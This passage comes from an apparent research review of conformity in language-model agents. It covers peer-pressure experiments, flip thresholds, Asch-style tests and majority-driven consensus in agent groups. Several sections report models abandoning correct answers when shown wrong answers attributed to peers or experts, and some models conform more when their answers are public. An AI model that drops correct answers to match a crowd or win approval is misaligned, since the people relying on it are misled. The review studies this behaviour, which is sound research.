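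For q of 6 or more, the transition becomes abrupt. At an even split, seven random peers agree only about once in 64 tries, so conformity has almost no effect. Once 89% of the group holds K, seven random peers all hold K 44% of the time, so conformity can maintain that majority even though it could hardly have created it from an even split.

With q = 7, Nyczka and colleagues find that an even split and the two majorities are equally stable when p, the share of decisions that agents make independently, is about 11%. According to their equations, a group that starts with a large majority keeps it until p rises to about 12.3%. At that point the split is roughly 82 to 18, and the majority collapses. If p then decreases, the group stays evenly split until p drops below 8.6%. This hysteresis appears as p changes, even though neither option is favoured. A steep jump in the size of the majority would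 therefore not by itself contradict the theory, but it would rule out the plain tanh curve with no bias.

### Independence and contrariness

An agent that doesn't conform may also oppose its peers on purpose. In one version that Nyczka and colleagues study, an agent faced with q unanimous peers takes the opposite opinion with probability p and otherwise adopts theirs. The critical value of p is then (q − 1)/(2q), and the transition is continuous for every q.

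| Peers who must agree (q) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical share of independent decisions | 33% | 33% | 20% | 11% (abrupt) | 7% (abrupt) |
| Critical share of contrary decisions | 25% | 33% | 40% | 43% | 44% |

The two rows move in opposite directions because independent agents ignore their peers, while contrary agents need a unanimous group to oppose. As q rises, unanimous groups become rarer, which weakens both conformity and contrariness but leaves independence unchanged. Suppose agents fail to conform in 30% of decisions with q = 5. The group stays divided if they answer at random in those decisions, but forms a lasting majority if they oppose their peers. An experimenter who measures only how often agents conform therefore cannot predict the outcome.

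It also matters whether the same agents are independent every time. Starnini and colleagues distinguish fixed roles from roles drawn afresh at each decision, and note that the choice can change the type of transition. Under the rules above with q = 5, preventing a majority requires 80% of agents to be permanent coin-tossers, or 20% of decisions to be coin tosses if every agent is sometimes independent. The second threshold is lower because an agent that is sometimes independent may replace its opinion with a coin toss, while a permanent conformist keeps its opinion between the rare occasions when five peers agree.

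### What the models assume

All the calculations with β assume a fixed response curve, with the same β and h for every agent, at all times and for any group size. In the quiz experiments, however, the students' curve became steeper as they saw more earlier choices. If β depends on group size, a group can cross the critical point just by growing or shrinking.

The models also assume well-mixed contact, so that every agent responds to the same average. Bouchaud points out that agents don't need to consult everyone else for this, as long as the average is public, as with book sales or an opinion poll. When agents see only some of the others, the results may or may not change. *Nonlinear q-voter model involving nonconformity on networks* (Anugraha NQZ, Muslim and colleagues, 2023) compares a well-mixed group with a network in which a few agents have very many contacts, and concludes that both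 have the critical exponents of the mean-field magnet. Hysteresis is more easily lost. *Chains of Mean Field Models* (2011) links many well-mixed groups in a row, each influencing its neighbours, and the range of bias in which an opposing majority can last shrinks almost to nothing as the links reach further along the row.

The random part of each decision has to be independent of the others. Independent errors largely cancel in a large group, but an influence that pushes every agent the same way doesn't cancel and acts like a shift in h. In the example with β = 0.8, a push of 0.1 turned an even split into 67 to 33. An experimenter who did not know about the push might mistake this for spontaneous herding, even though the group is below its critical point.

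Finally, the theory assumes that agents have no memory beyond the current split. Bouchaud adds a simple reluctance to reconsider, in the form of a fixed probability that an agent keeps its previous choice, and this slows the group without changing where it settles. The results can change if agents become more reluctant the longer they have held an opinion, which physicists call ageing. Starnini and colleagues describe its effect on a model in which agents copy one random peer and occasionally change their minds spontaneously. The model's change from disorder to agreement normally occurs only in finite groups and disappears as the group grows, but ageing makes it a true phase transition.

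## What share of disagreeing peers makes one agent change its answer?

The models in the last section calculate what a group will do from a response curve. With a language-model agent, an experimenter can measure that curve directly by inventing the peers and varying how many of them disagree. In this section, "threshold" means the flip threshold, the share of disagreeing peers at which one agent changes its answer half the time. Measured thresholds run from about 40% to 95%. Many questions with a clear right answer have no threshold, because the agent usually keeps its answer even when every peer disagrees.

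### Thresholds on questions of opinion

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports the most direct test. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions, such as whether it valued the economic aspects of green energy. The prompt told the model that it had previously answered "Yes" (or "No"), gave the percentages of its ten peers who had answered the same and the opposite, and asked for a final one-word answer. They invented both the earlier answer and the peers, and varied the share who disagreed from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

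The 45 questions covered three topics, framed each in moral, economic or societal terms, and asked about the model's values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions. The paper reports 30 repetitions per condition in its method section but 50 in its graphs. Either way, a flip rate near one half is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points, so small differences between thresholds mean little.

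The flip rate usually followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, climbing steeply and then levelling off. The table gives the thresholds for green energy, averaged over the three framings. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Question about | From "Yes" to "No" | From "No" to "Yes" | Share of peers saying "Yes" at which either answer tends to last | Bias towards "Yes" (h) |
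|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% | 15–63% | +0.22 |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% | 20–62% | +0.18 |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% | 31–68% | +0.01 |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% | 23–84% | −0.08 |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% | 37–93% | −0.30 |

In the bottom row, an agent holding "Yes" switches once 63% of its peers say "No", which leaves 37% saying "Yes". An agent holding "No" switches only when 93% say "Yes". When the share of peers saying "Yes" is between 37% and 93%, the agent tends to keep whichever answer the prompt assigned to it. The midpoint of that range, 65%, measures the agent's bias, and its width measures the agent's attachment to its earlier answer.

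Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the high threshold for attitudes to negativity bias in people, who give bad news more weight than good. The wording of the questions could be a simpler explanation. One of the attitude questions asks whether the model feels positively about green energy "because it's a morally right choice". Someone who likes green energy for other reasons could honestly answer "No". Four of the fifteen green-energy questions include a reason like this, and these have the four highest thresholds for switching from "No" to "Yes", between 85% and 95%. The other eleven have thresholds between 55% and 75%.

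The topic mattered less. The average threshold for changing a "Yes" answer was 74% for green energy, 70% for responsible AI and 64% for mandatory vaccination.

The choice of model mattered more. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert repeated the economic questions about green energy with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found thresholds of roughly 40–50%, although it too needed extreme disagreement to move from "No" to "Yes" on attitudes. A threshold of 40% is odd for a conformist, because an agent with four of ten peers against it is still in the majority, yet it changes its answer half the time. An unbiased agent that followed the S-shaped formula and had no attachment to its earlier answer would have a threshold of exactly 50%.

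### Asch's lines and questions with a right answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one participant among seven to nine confederates and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials all the confederates named the same wrong line before the participant's turn. Participants gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of these trials. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, note that in such experiments conformity stops rising once there are three or four confederates.

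On average, people conformed well under 50% of the time even with everyone against them, so Asch's task has no flip threshold. The same is true of most language models on questions they can answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, using only questions that each model answered correctly alone. They showed the model each question again in a fresh conversation, along with answers from seven participants who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. On average, the models adopted that letter 13.3% of the time. One small model did so 40.8% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 16.9%. The average fell to 6.7% when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

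The difference between 13% and 32% is not enough to show that models are more independent than people, because the tasks and settings differed. Asch's participants judged lines by eye and answered in front of other people, while the models answered nine kinds of text question, ranging from comparing lines drawn in typed characters to solving logic puzzles.

The S-shaped formula shows how a threshold can go missing. Suppose a share d of an agent's peers disagree with it, so that the group opinion, counted in favour of its own answer, is m = 1 − 2d. The agent is evenly torn when m = −h. If it prefers its own answer by odds of r to 1 when its peers are evenly split, the formula gives h = ln(r)/(2β), and so

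flip threshold = ½ + ln(r)/(4β).

With a majority force of β = 2, an agent that picks its own answer 70% of the time when its peers are evenly split has a threshold of 61%, and one that picks it 95% of the time has a threshold of 87%. For an agent at 99%, the formula gives 107%, which no group of peers can reach, though unanimous peers would still change its answer 36% of the time. Agents can therefore conform rarely on easy questions even when the majority force is strong, so a low conformity rate on those questions does not by itself show whether a group of these agents is above its critical point.

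### How plausible the peers' answer is

The formula implies that an agent should switch more readily to an answer it already finds plausible. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested this with a single peer in *Herd Behavior*. They recorded the probability an agent gave to each option of a multiple-choice question, then showed it one of the options as a peer's answer. Agents changed their answer 48% of the time when the peer gave their second choice, 33% when the peer's answer was drawn at random from the agent's own probabilities, 29% when the peer gave the option they had found least likely, and 3% when the peer agreed with them.

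Agents flipped most often when they gave their own first answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Cho and colleagues call the probability of the peer's answer the agent's perceived confidence in its peer, but they measure it before any peer appears, so it reflects how plausible the agent finds the answer itself. The type of question made an even larger difference. When the peer gave the agent's second-choice answer, flip rates ranged from 9% on school science questions to 69% on a survey of global opinions.

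Newer models show the same dependence. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, for example with an adjective for the destruction of the rainforest. It then chose among four words, both alone and after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants had all picked one of its less preferred words. Each condition had 100 trials.

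| Word chosen by ten participants, against the model's favourite | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

The rise in the first row varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But no model moved more than 2 points towards a word far in meaning, however many participants chose it.

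A single participant produced a 22-point rise in the first row. The average effect grew as participants were added, up to five, and changed by less than three points between five and ten. The participants were always unanimous, so the share of disagreeing peers was 100% whether there was one or ten. The share therefore can't be the only thing that matters, and a later section covers the number of peers.

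Bellina and colleagues varied the difficulty of the question. They showed 12 open-weight models three coloured squares and a list of up to ten wrong answers from other participants, then asked which of the outer two squares matched the middle one. They used only images that a model got right with near-certainty when alone. Most models gave the wrong answer more often as the list grew, and some gave it almost every time. In a few large models, the effect levelled off at three or four participants, as it does in people. Models conformed more when the two colours were closer.

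Bellina and colleagues found that a model's internal score for the right answer had no consistent effect, but they had already removed every image about which a model was unsure, so confidence varied little among the rest. This may be why their result seems to contradict Cho and colleagues' finding about confidence.

### Allies and group labels

When one confederate gave the right answer, Asch's participants went along with the wrong majority only about 5.5% of the time. A smooth response curve predicts some of the drop from the rate under a unanimous majority. One ally among seven peers lowers disagreement from 100% to 86%. For the agent in the last example, who yields to unanimous peers 36% of the time, the formula gives 15% at that level of disagreement. Asch's drop was steeper, so people seem to respond to the break in unanimity itself as well as to the share of peers who disagree.

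The evidence on language models conflicts. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, conformity fell markedly when one answer in five was correct and almost disappeared when the answers were evenly split. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes tests with one subject and six other agents. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% when all six agreed to 32.6% when only three did, and the drop from six to five was especially large. But in another version, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority shrank from six to five.

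Soffer and colleagues found that an ally's effect depended on group labels. They told each model that it belonged to a group, such as "Group Blue" or the AI assistants in a study, and labelled every peer as a member of the same group or another one. The rates below are averages over three kinds of label.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
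| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally, meaning a peer that gave the right answer, had almost no effect when it came from the same group as the majority. An ally from the other group strengthened whatever effect the majority's label already had, so when the majority came from the model's own group, adding this ally made the model more likely to answer wrongly. People respond to group labels even more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

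The response curve depends only on how many peers hold each answer, so it includes none of these factors. Changing the labels produces a different curve.

Peers' occupations and credentials also affect conformity. The models tested by Bellina and colleagues conformed more to scientists, judges and policemen than to unnamed participants, and less to children and chatbots. Those tested by Soffer and colleagues followed peers labelled as AI more than unlabelled ones, but only when the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants themselves. Calling a majority that was wrong "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, although the models could not check the claim.

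### Tallies, lists and reasons

Cho and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the same peers in a prompt. When the prompt gave a count ("X agents think the answer is A") or a percentage, agents changed their answers much more often once disagreeing peers outnumbered agreeing ones, much as in a majority rule. This jump disappeared when the prompt listed the agents by name or gave their answers one by one. Agents then changed their answer often when two or fewer peers agreed with them, but tended to keep it when three or more did, even if many others disagreed.

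When agents read a list of their peers' answers, the number of peers who agree with an agent matters more than the share who disagree. An agent that keeps its answer when three peers agree with it would seem to have a flip threshold above 50% among six peers and above 70% among ten. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their agents percentages, so their thresholds may not carry over to a debate in which agents read one another's answers in turn.

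Agents also changed their answers more often when the disagreeing peers came first. They did so most often when every peer gave a reason, but reasons made hardly any difference on questions of opinion.

### How much of the pull needs a speaker?

All these experiments put a wrong answer into the prompt and attribute it to peers, so a model might be responding to the repeated answer rather than to the peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing any mention of peers. Six open-weight models answered questions from seven datasets and then saw their own answer followed by six inserted lines. In the main condition, each line gave a wrong answer in the form "The answer is B", without naming a speaker. The models then answered again, with the sampling temperature set to 0 to remove randomness.

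With no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, a rate Hu and Qu call a speaker-free floor. A panel of expert professors raised the rate by only 12.9 points, to 79.4%, and labels such as "Person 1" lowered it to 57.4%. When the prompt only asked the models to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers.

The format of the lines does not seem to explain the floor. Paraphrasing the lines left it at 65.9%. Naming an option that did not exist reduced it to 15.2%, so the models were not copying just any letter. In a separate test on two of the models, describing the lines as an "unrelated random string" cut the rate from 97% to 52%, while attributing them to a retrieved reference or an expert kept it near 99%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, whoever gives it.

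As a further control, Hu and Qu inserted six lines that gave the correct answer. The models still abandoned some correct answers, even though every line supported them. Conformity to the inserted answer cannot explain these changes, so subtracting them gives a better measure of how much the content of the lines mattered.

| Source of the six lines | Correct answers abandoned when the lines are wrong | Correct answers abandoned when the lines are right | Difference |
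|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 66.5% | 25.7% | 41 points |
| "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 24.8% | 33 points |
| Named people in conversation | 66.8% | 16.2% | 51 points |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 15.7% | 64 points |

By this measure the expert panel adds 23 points to the floor instead of 13, and named people add 10 instead of almost none. Hu and Qu's figures for the probability that moved to the wrong option follow the same order, at 0.21 without a speaker, 0.29 with named people and 0.37 with experts. About two-thirds of the experts' effect remains without a speaker, so the main finding holds, but the effect of a believable speaker is larger than in the headline figures.

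The repeated text also makes the effect of "share of peers" harder to interpret, because part of the apparent response to the number of disagreeing peers may be a response to repetition. In another test on two models, a single unattributed line overturned 92% of correct answers, while one named speaker overturned 51%. With six lines, the rates were 75% for repeated text and 63% for six different speakers.

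These six models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest current models may have a lower floor. Nobody has measured a floor for flip thresholds, and doing so would be hard because a sentence such as "70% answered the opposite" necessarily refers to people who answered.

### Conforming for approval

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, a person treats other people's answers as evidence about what is right. In normative conformity, a person goes along to be accepted or to avoid conflict, perhaps without believing the answer. The conformity that remains when answers aren't attributed to any speaker looks informational. To test for normative conformity, experimenters change who will see the agent's answer and keep the peers' answers the same.

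*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no right answer, whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple. In the main comparison, the prompt gave the agent a private preference and said that four other members held the opposite opinion. One sentence then described the ballot as either secret or open, with names visible to everyone in the open ballot. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was open. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the open ballot alone but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of the changes.

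Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set the temperature at or near 0 for every model that allowed it. At that setting a model gives almost the same reply each time, so 120 runs provide little more evidence than a few. Varying the wording is a better test of the result, and Bellina and colleagues did this by writing 100 pairs of sentences telling a model that other participants would, or would not, see its answer. Most of their 12 models conformed significantly more when the answer was public.

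Bito and colleagues also compared how Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity changed when they made the ballot public and when they said that the peers had inspected the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. The researchers suggest that normative and informational conformity have different internal mechanisms. But any two sentences with different meanings should produce different activity. A comparison with two unrelated sentences would show how much of the difference is related to conformity.

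The experiments show that an audience changes some models' answers while the evidence stays the same, but not whether those models want approval. Text written by people contains many speakers who agree more in public than in private, and a model trained to continue such text could reproduce the pattern without wanting approval.

### When agents have to work out what their peers think

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) criticises these experiments in an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. It sets out six requirements, two of which bear directly on conformity tests. Agents should interact with one another instead of reading statistics that the researcher made up, and they should not be able to tell what the experiment is about. Most tests fail the second requirement. When the auditors showed six leading models the instructions from studies of conformity and peer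 influence, at least half of the models identified the purpose in about 84% of the studies.

The auditors then rebuilt Cho and colleagues' experiment. The tested agent took part in a round-table discussion and had to infer its peers' opinions from what they said, instead of seeing a tally of their choices. Flipping decreased, and in some configurations it vanished. The auditors conclude that the reported herd behaviour is probably an artefact of the method.

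Their own statistics support a milder conclusion. Over 2,152 observations, the odds of flipping were 1.54 times as high in the original design as in the discussion design. If agents flipped 48% of the time in the original, they would flip about 37% of the time in the discussion. The redesign also changed several things at once. In a conversation, an agent may not notice that most others disagree, and neither agents nor people can conform to a majority they haven't noticed.

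*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (August 2026) found conformity in conversation too, in groups where 80% of the agents privately opposed a position that they heard others support. The original prompt told dissenting agents that the group seemed supportive and that they should try to fit in. Removing the statement about the group lowered conformity by 3.2 percentage points on average over eight models, and removing the instruction to fit in lowered it by 14. Agents still conformed when they had only a private belief and the conversation. When asked privately afterwards, they underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 points.

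Defenders of the original tests also argue, and the auditors agree, that the principles apply to claims about human society. The audit exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. In a multi-agent debate, the software pastes the other agents' answers into the prompt, so a test that does the same closely imitates such a debate, even though it poorly imitates human conversation.

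The objection that models recognise the experiment is harder to dismiss. A model that identifies an Asch test may give the answer it associates with Asch's participants. The auditors found such an effect when they rebuilt a different experiment, on friendships and enmities within groups of three. When they hid its purpose, the share of outcomes matching a well-known theory fell by 26 percentage points, and agents that could tell the purpose often cited the theory in their reasoning. For the herd experiment, though, they did not separate the effect of recognition from that of the other changes. Soffer and colleagues found neither the roughly 32% conformity nor the strong ally effect that one would expect if the 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* were acting out Asch's results. Hu and Qu's models also gave up correct answers in response to lines in a "corrupted log", which resembles no famous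 experiment.

### What a flip threshold describes

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers far more often in Hu and Qu's experiments than in those of Soffer and colleagues. Soffer and colleagues found that seven unanimous peers changed each model's answer on at most 17% of the questions it could answer. In Hu and Qu's experiments, a single named speaker overturned 51% of the models' correct answers, and six overturned 63%. The questions overlapped only in part, and the procedures also differed. In these tests, Hu and Qu promoted the wrong option that the model found most likely and asked for a second answer in the same conversation as the first, whereas Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation.

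No single percentage can therefore describe how conformist a model is. Gemini 1.5 Flash's thresholds on just one topic range from 55% to 95%, depending on how the question is worded and which answer the agent starts from. The threshold also depends on how the prompt presents the agent's peers.

On the attitude questions, an even split is well inside the range where Gemini agents tend to keep whichever answer they already have, so few agents in an evenly split group would probably change theirs. De Marzo and colleagues' agents never see their own label, so nothing holds them at an even split. Predicting a group's behavior from its members therefore requires measuring the whole response curve from both starting answers, using the same prompt that the group will use.

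## Do groups of agents reach consensus when neither answer is better?

A choice between two meaningless options is a simple test of herding, because agents have no evidence and almost no preference that would lead them to resist their peers' choices. In the main experiment of this kind, groups of 50 agents always became unanimous with some leading models of 2024 and never with weaker ones. In this section, a "threshold" is a value of the majority force β, which measures the strength of influence. Because β can change with the number of agents, the thresholds also imply a maximum group size for consensus.

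### The experiment

*Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) appeared in its final form in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The study used ten models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), five from Anthropic (Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and one from Meta (Llama 3 70B).

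Each group starts evenly split between two labels, here K and Z. The agents have no memory, and they choose again one at a time after seeing a list of everyone else's labels. The list gives the other agents random names such as "X7v". The prompt refers to them as the agent's friends and does not mention agreement. A round has as many choices as there are agents, so each agent chooses about once per round.

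Most models slightly prefer one letter to the other, so the researchers swapped the two labels at random between steps to make this preference help each side equally often. Swapping failed for the labels "Yes" and "No" because agents preferred "Yes" so strongly that they did not reliably follow even a unanimous group.

For five of the models, the researchers ran 20 groups of 50 agents for ten rounds. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, and their final splits were all closer than 75 to 25. Llama 3 70B agents reached unanimity in some runs but not others.

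### One curve for nine of the ten models

De Marzo and colleagues then measured the response curve of all ten models in groups of 50. Nine of them fit the tanh formula for P(m), each with its own β. When the researchers plotted the choices against βm instead of m, the nine curves fell on top of one another, which physicists call a collapse. A single number, β, therefore describes most of the difference between these models.

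The collapse of the curves onto one another is less remarkable than it looks, because swapping the labels makes every curve symmetrical about an even split and fitting β matches their steepness. Only the rest of their shape could have differed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model with no measurable majority force, and it leaned slightly against small majorities. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model his team tested obeys the same law, but the preprint supports this for only nine of the ten.

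Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, tended to have a higher β (correlation 0.76). The correlation between β and the length of text a model can take in was 0.49 and not statistically significant. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that language understanding matters more than memory size, but ten models are too few to distinguish correlations this close. Experiments with running totals, covered later, suggest an opposite trend with capability.

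Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 did not substantially change the curves. If the randomness in the agents' choices came from sampling, this fivefold increase should have cut β to a fifth. A model therefore probably gives nearly the same answer each time it sees a particular list, and most of the variation comes from the random names and swapped labels in the lists. Similarly, differences between people's thresholds can act as noise in a human crowd.

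### From majority to unanimity

A lasting majority becomes possible once β exceeds 1, as the previous derivation showed, but unanimity takes more. Suppose everyone in a group of N agents holds K. The next agent to choose sees a unanimous list, so m = 1, and it picks Z with probability

1 − P(1) = 1/(1 + e^(2β)) ≈ e^(−2β).

As long as dissenters are rare, each agent holds Z with about this probability, so the expected number of dissenters is N·e^(−2β). It is below one when

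β > (ln N)/2.

This gives 1.96 for a group of 50 and 3.45 for a group of 1,000, and so three regimes:

| What the group does | β in a group of 50 | β in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuates around an even split | below 1 | below 1 |
| Keeps a majority, with some dissenters | 1 to 1.96 | 1 to 3.45 |
| Reaches full consensus | above 1.96 | above 3.45 |

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same boundary differently, by finding when chance fluctuations around the group's settled majority are large enough to reach m = 1. Their equation gives (ln 2N)/2, which they simplify to (ln N)/2. Keeping the factor of 2 raises the boundary for 50 agents from 1.96 to 2.30, so the boundary is only approximate. In the same model, a group of 50 with β = 1.96 is unanimous about a third of the time.

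Small groups in the middle regime can still become unanimous by chance. At β = 1.5, a group of 50 that has settled on a side is unanimous about 5% of the time, while a group of 500 almost never is. The average time to reach consensus therefore grows exponentially with group size in this regime, but only slowly when β is well above (ln N)/2. A group of 50 in the middle regime would give mixed results like those of Llama 3 70B.

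### The critical group size

Consensus needs a higher β in larger groups, but De Marzo and colleagues found that β eventually fell as groups grew in every model they followed. They tested groups of 10 or more agents, going up to 1,000 for the strongest models. The size at which β drops below (ln N)/2 is the critical group size, beyond which full consensus becomes unlikely. ScienceAlert gives the published values, and the last column below is calculated from the formula.

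| Model | Critical group size | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000, possibly more | 3.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | – |

The critical size depends on what counts as agreement. In the 2024 version of the study, De Marzo and colleagues set the limit at β = 1, where a lasting majority disappears, and found a critical size of about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. The two sets of figures are compatible because up to about 30 Llama agents can become unanimous, groups of 30 to 50 keep a majority but have some dissenters, and larger groups stay divided.

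The time simulated groups took to agree is consistent with this. It rose steeply for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o as groups approached their limits. For GPT-4 Turbo, it followed the magnet model with β = 3.75 up to 1,000 agents. However, in the 2024 version, the result for 1,000 agents comes from a single run, and the result for 500 agents is an average of three runs.

The agents have no memory and don't see their own label, so they can't stick to a decision. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks each label about half the time, whichever one it held before. The University of Konstanz's press release, published on AlphaGalileo as *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, is therefore wrong to describe groups above the limit as splitting into "two factions that each stick to their respective decision".

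### Why does the majority force fall?

A longer list might make it harder for a model to tell which label is ahead, or the model might still tell but give the majority less weight in its answer.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the first possibility by showing the models a plain sequence of Ks and Zs and asking which letter was more frequent. In the harder version, each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no majority force, was right 84% of the time with 51 letters and 80% with 501. On the S-shaped curve, 80% on this task corresponds to a β of about 8. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.5% to 76%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 82.5% to 93%. The researchers conclude that the majority force weakens because of the social nature of the main prompt, not merely because the models count poorly.

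A row of letters is easier to read than a list of names and labels, though. In an earlier test, De Marzo and colleagues kept the list of friends but asked GPT-4 Turbo which opinion the majority supported. The response curve was much steeper than when they asked which opinion the model wanted to support, but the curve still flattened as the list grew. So at least part of the decline in that model comes from difficulty reading the list.

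In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the critical group size depends entirely on how well a model can read the other agents' answers, and so calls it a limit of perception. When Itkin added the total for each label to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's β stopped falling with group size.

But one of Itkin's own controls suggests that the length of the list alone doesn't hide the majority from GPT-4o. When the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, the model's β did not fall with group size either. Adding the totals may have worked by making the majority more prominent. Most likely, these models can usually identify the majority, but it influences which opinion they support less as the list grows. Either way, a developer could greatly raise the group size at which GPT-4o agents still agree by adding one line of totals to the prompt.

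### Newer models

All ten models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024. Itkin used the same prompt on six models, including three newer ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost always followed even slight majorities at every group size. DeepSeek's chat model had a β of about 1.9 regardless of group size.

Itkin concludes that none of these three has a critical group size, because β stays above 1. This holds for a lasting majority but not for unanimity. With β = 1.9, full consensus is possible under the formula only up to about 45 agents. A group of 1,000 such agents would settle at a majority of about 97%, with about 27 dissenters at any moment.

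Itkin found that β does fall for the older models. By the β = 1 standard, GPT-4o's limit was about 900 agents, six times the figure in the 2024 study. Itkin does not claim to match the original values and says the method overestimates β in small groups, but such a large gap still means the critical sizes are rough estimates at best.

The wording of the prompt can matter too. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions in the original study. GPT-4 Turbo's curve hardly changed, but Llama 3 70B's curve lost its tanh shape with two of them, so its critical size of 30 is specific to the prompt as well as the model.

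In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues measured β again, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. It stayed stable or rose slightly as groups grew. The options were real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", which might explain why β did not fall. But the three newer models Itkin tested showed no decline with neutral letters either, which suggests that the models themselves have changed. The majority force seems to weaken with group size only in certain models, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

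### Is this a phase transition?

De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curve and inferred the transition from it. This inference is unusually safe for these agents because each agent's choice depends only on its peers' current labels. The number of agents holding K therefore describes the whole group, and the curve gives the probability of every possible next step, which is enough to calculate what the group will do.

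A direct demonstration would require raising β past 1 in groups of several sizes and checking that the change sharpens as the groups get larger. De Marzo and colleagues instead compared different models and group sizes. They had no easy way to adjust β within one model, since temperature hardly affects it.

The bigger difficulty is that a phase transition is defined in the limit of large groups, and adding agents can change β. In the magnet model, β stays fixed as the group grows. Very large groups of a language model's agents are all divided if β falls below 1 and stays there, and all have a majority if β levels off above 1. Neither case produces a transition at a critical size that becomes sharper with more agents. Itkin makes a similar objection and recommends measuring β at each group size to find where it crosses 1.

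The β needed for full consensus rises without limit as the group size N grows, so at any fixed β a large enough group always has dissenters. This boundary is therefore not a phase transition either.

Another of Itkin's findings casts doubt on whether the transition is continuous. Agents followed a 75 to 25 majority every time, whatever the group size, and only their response to slight majorities weakened. An agent on a tanh curve with β = 1 would follow a 75 to 25 majority only 73% of the time. If agents near the critical size still follow it every time, despite responding that weakly to slight majorities, their curve has a different shape there. A group would then stay split if it started evenly split, but become unanimous if it started at 75 to 25. That would resemble the abrupt transition in the q-voter model more than the continuous one in a magnet. In the original study, De Marzo and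 colleagues started every group from an even split, so their runs can't show which type of transition occurs.

### The comparison with Dunbar's number

"Beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups, and extrapolated the relationship to people. Estimates of human group size range from about 150 to 300. De Marzo and colleagues plot a human value of about 200 next to the models' critical sizes, and report that critical size grows exponentially with MMLU score. In the 2024 version, they left GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the exponential fit because both lie far above it.

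According to the slides for Garcia's talk *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, human groups depend on people remembering who others are in order to predict their behaviour, and language lets people maintain larger groups. The comparison was meant to test whether the size of cohesive groups of agents also depends on cognitive ability.

But the agents in the experiment remember nobody and know one another only by random names. The program gives each agent a complete, up-to-date list of everyone's choices, which people in informal groups never have. Dunbar's number measures how many relationships a person can maintain, not how many people can settle an arbitrary choice between two options. A fair comparison would give people the same list and the same question. A person could count the labels on a list of 1,000 names, so the human limit on this task might be well above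 200.

### When agents are told to agree

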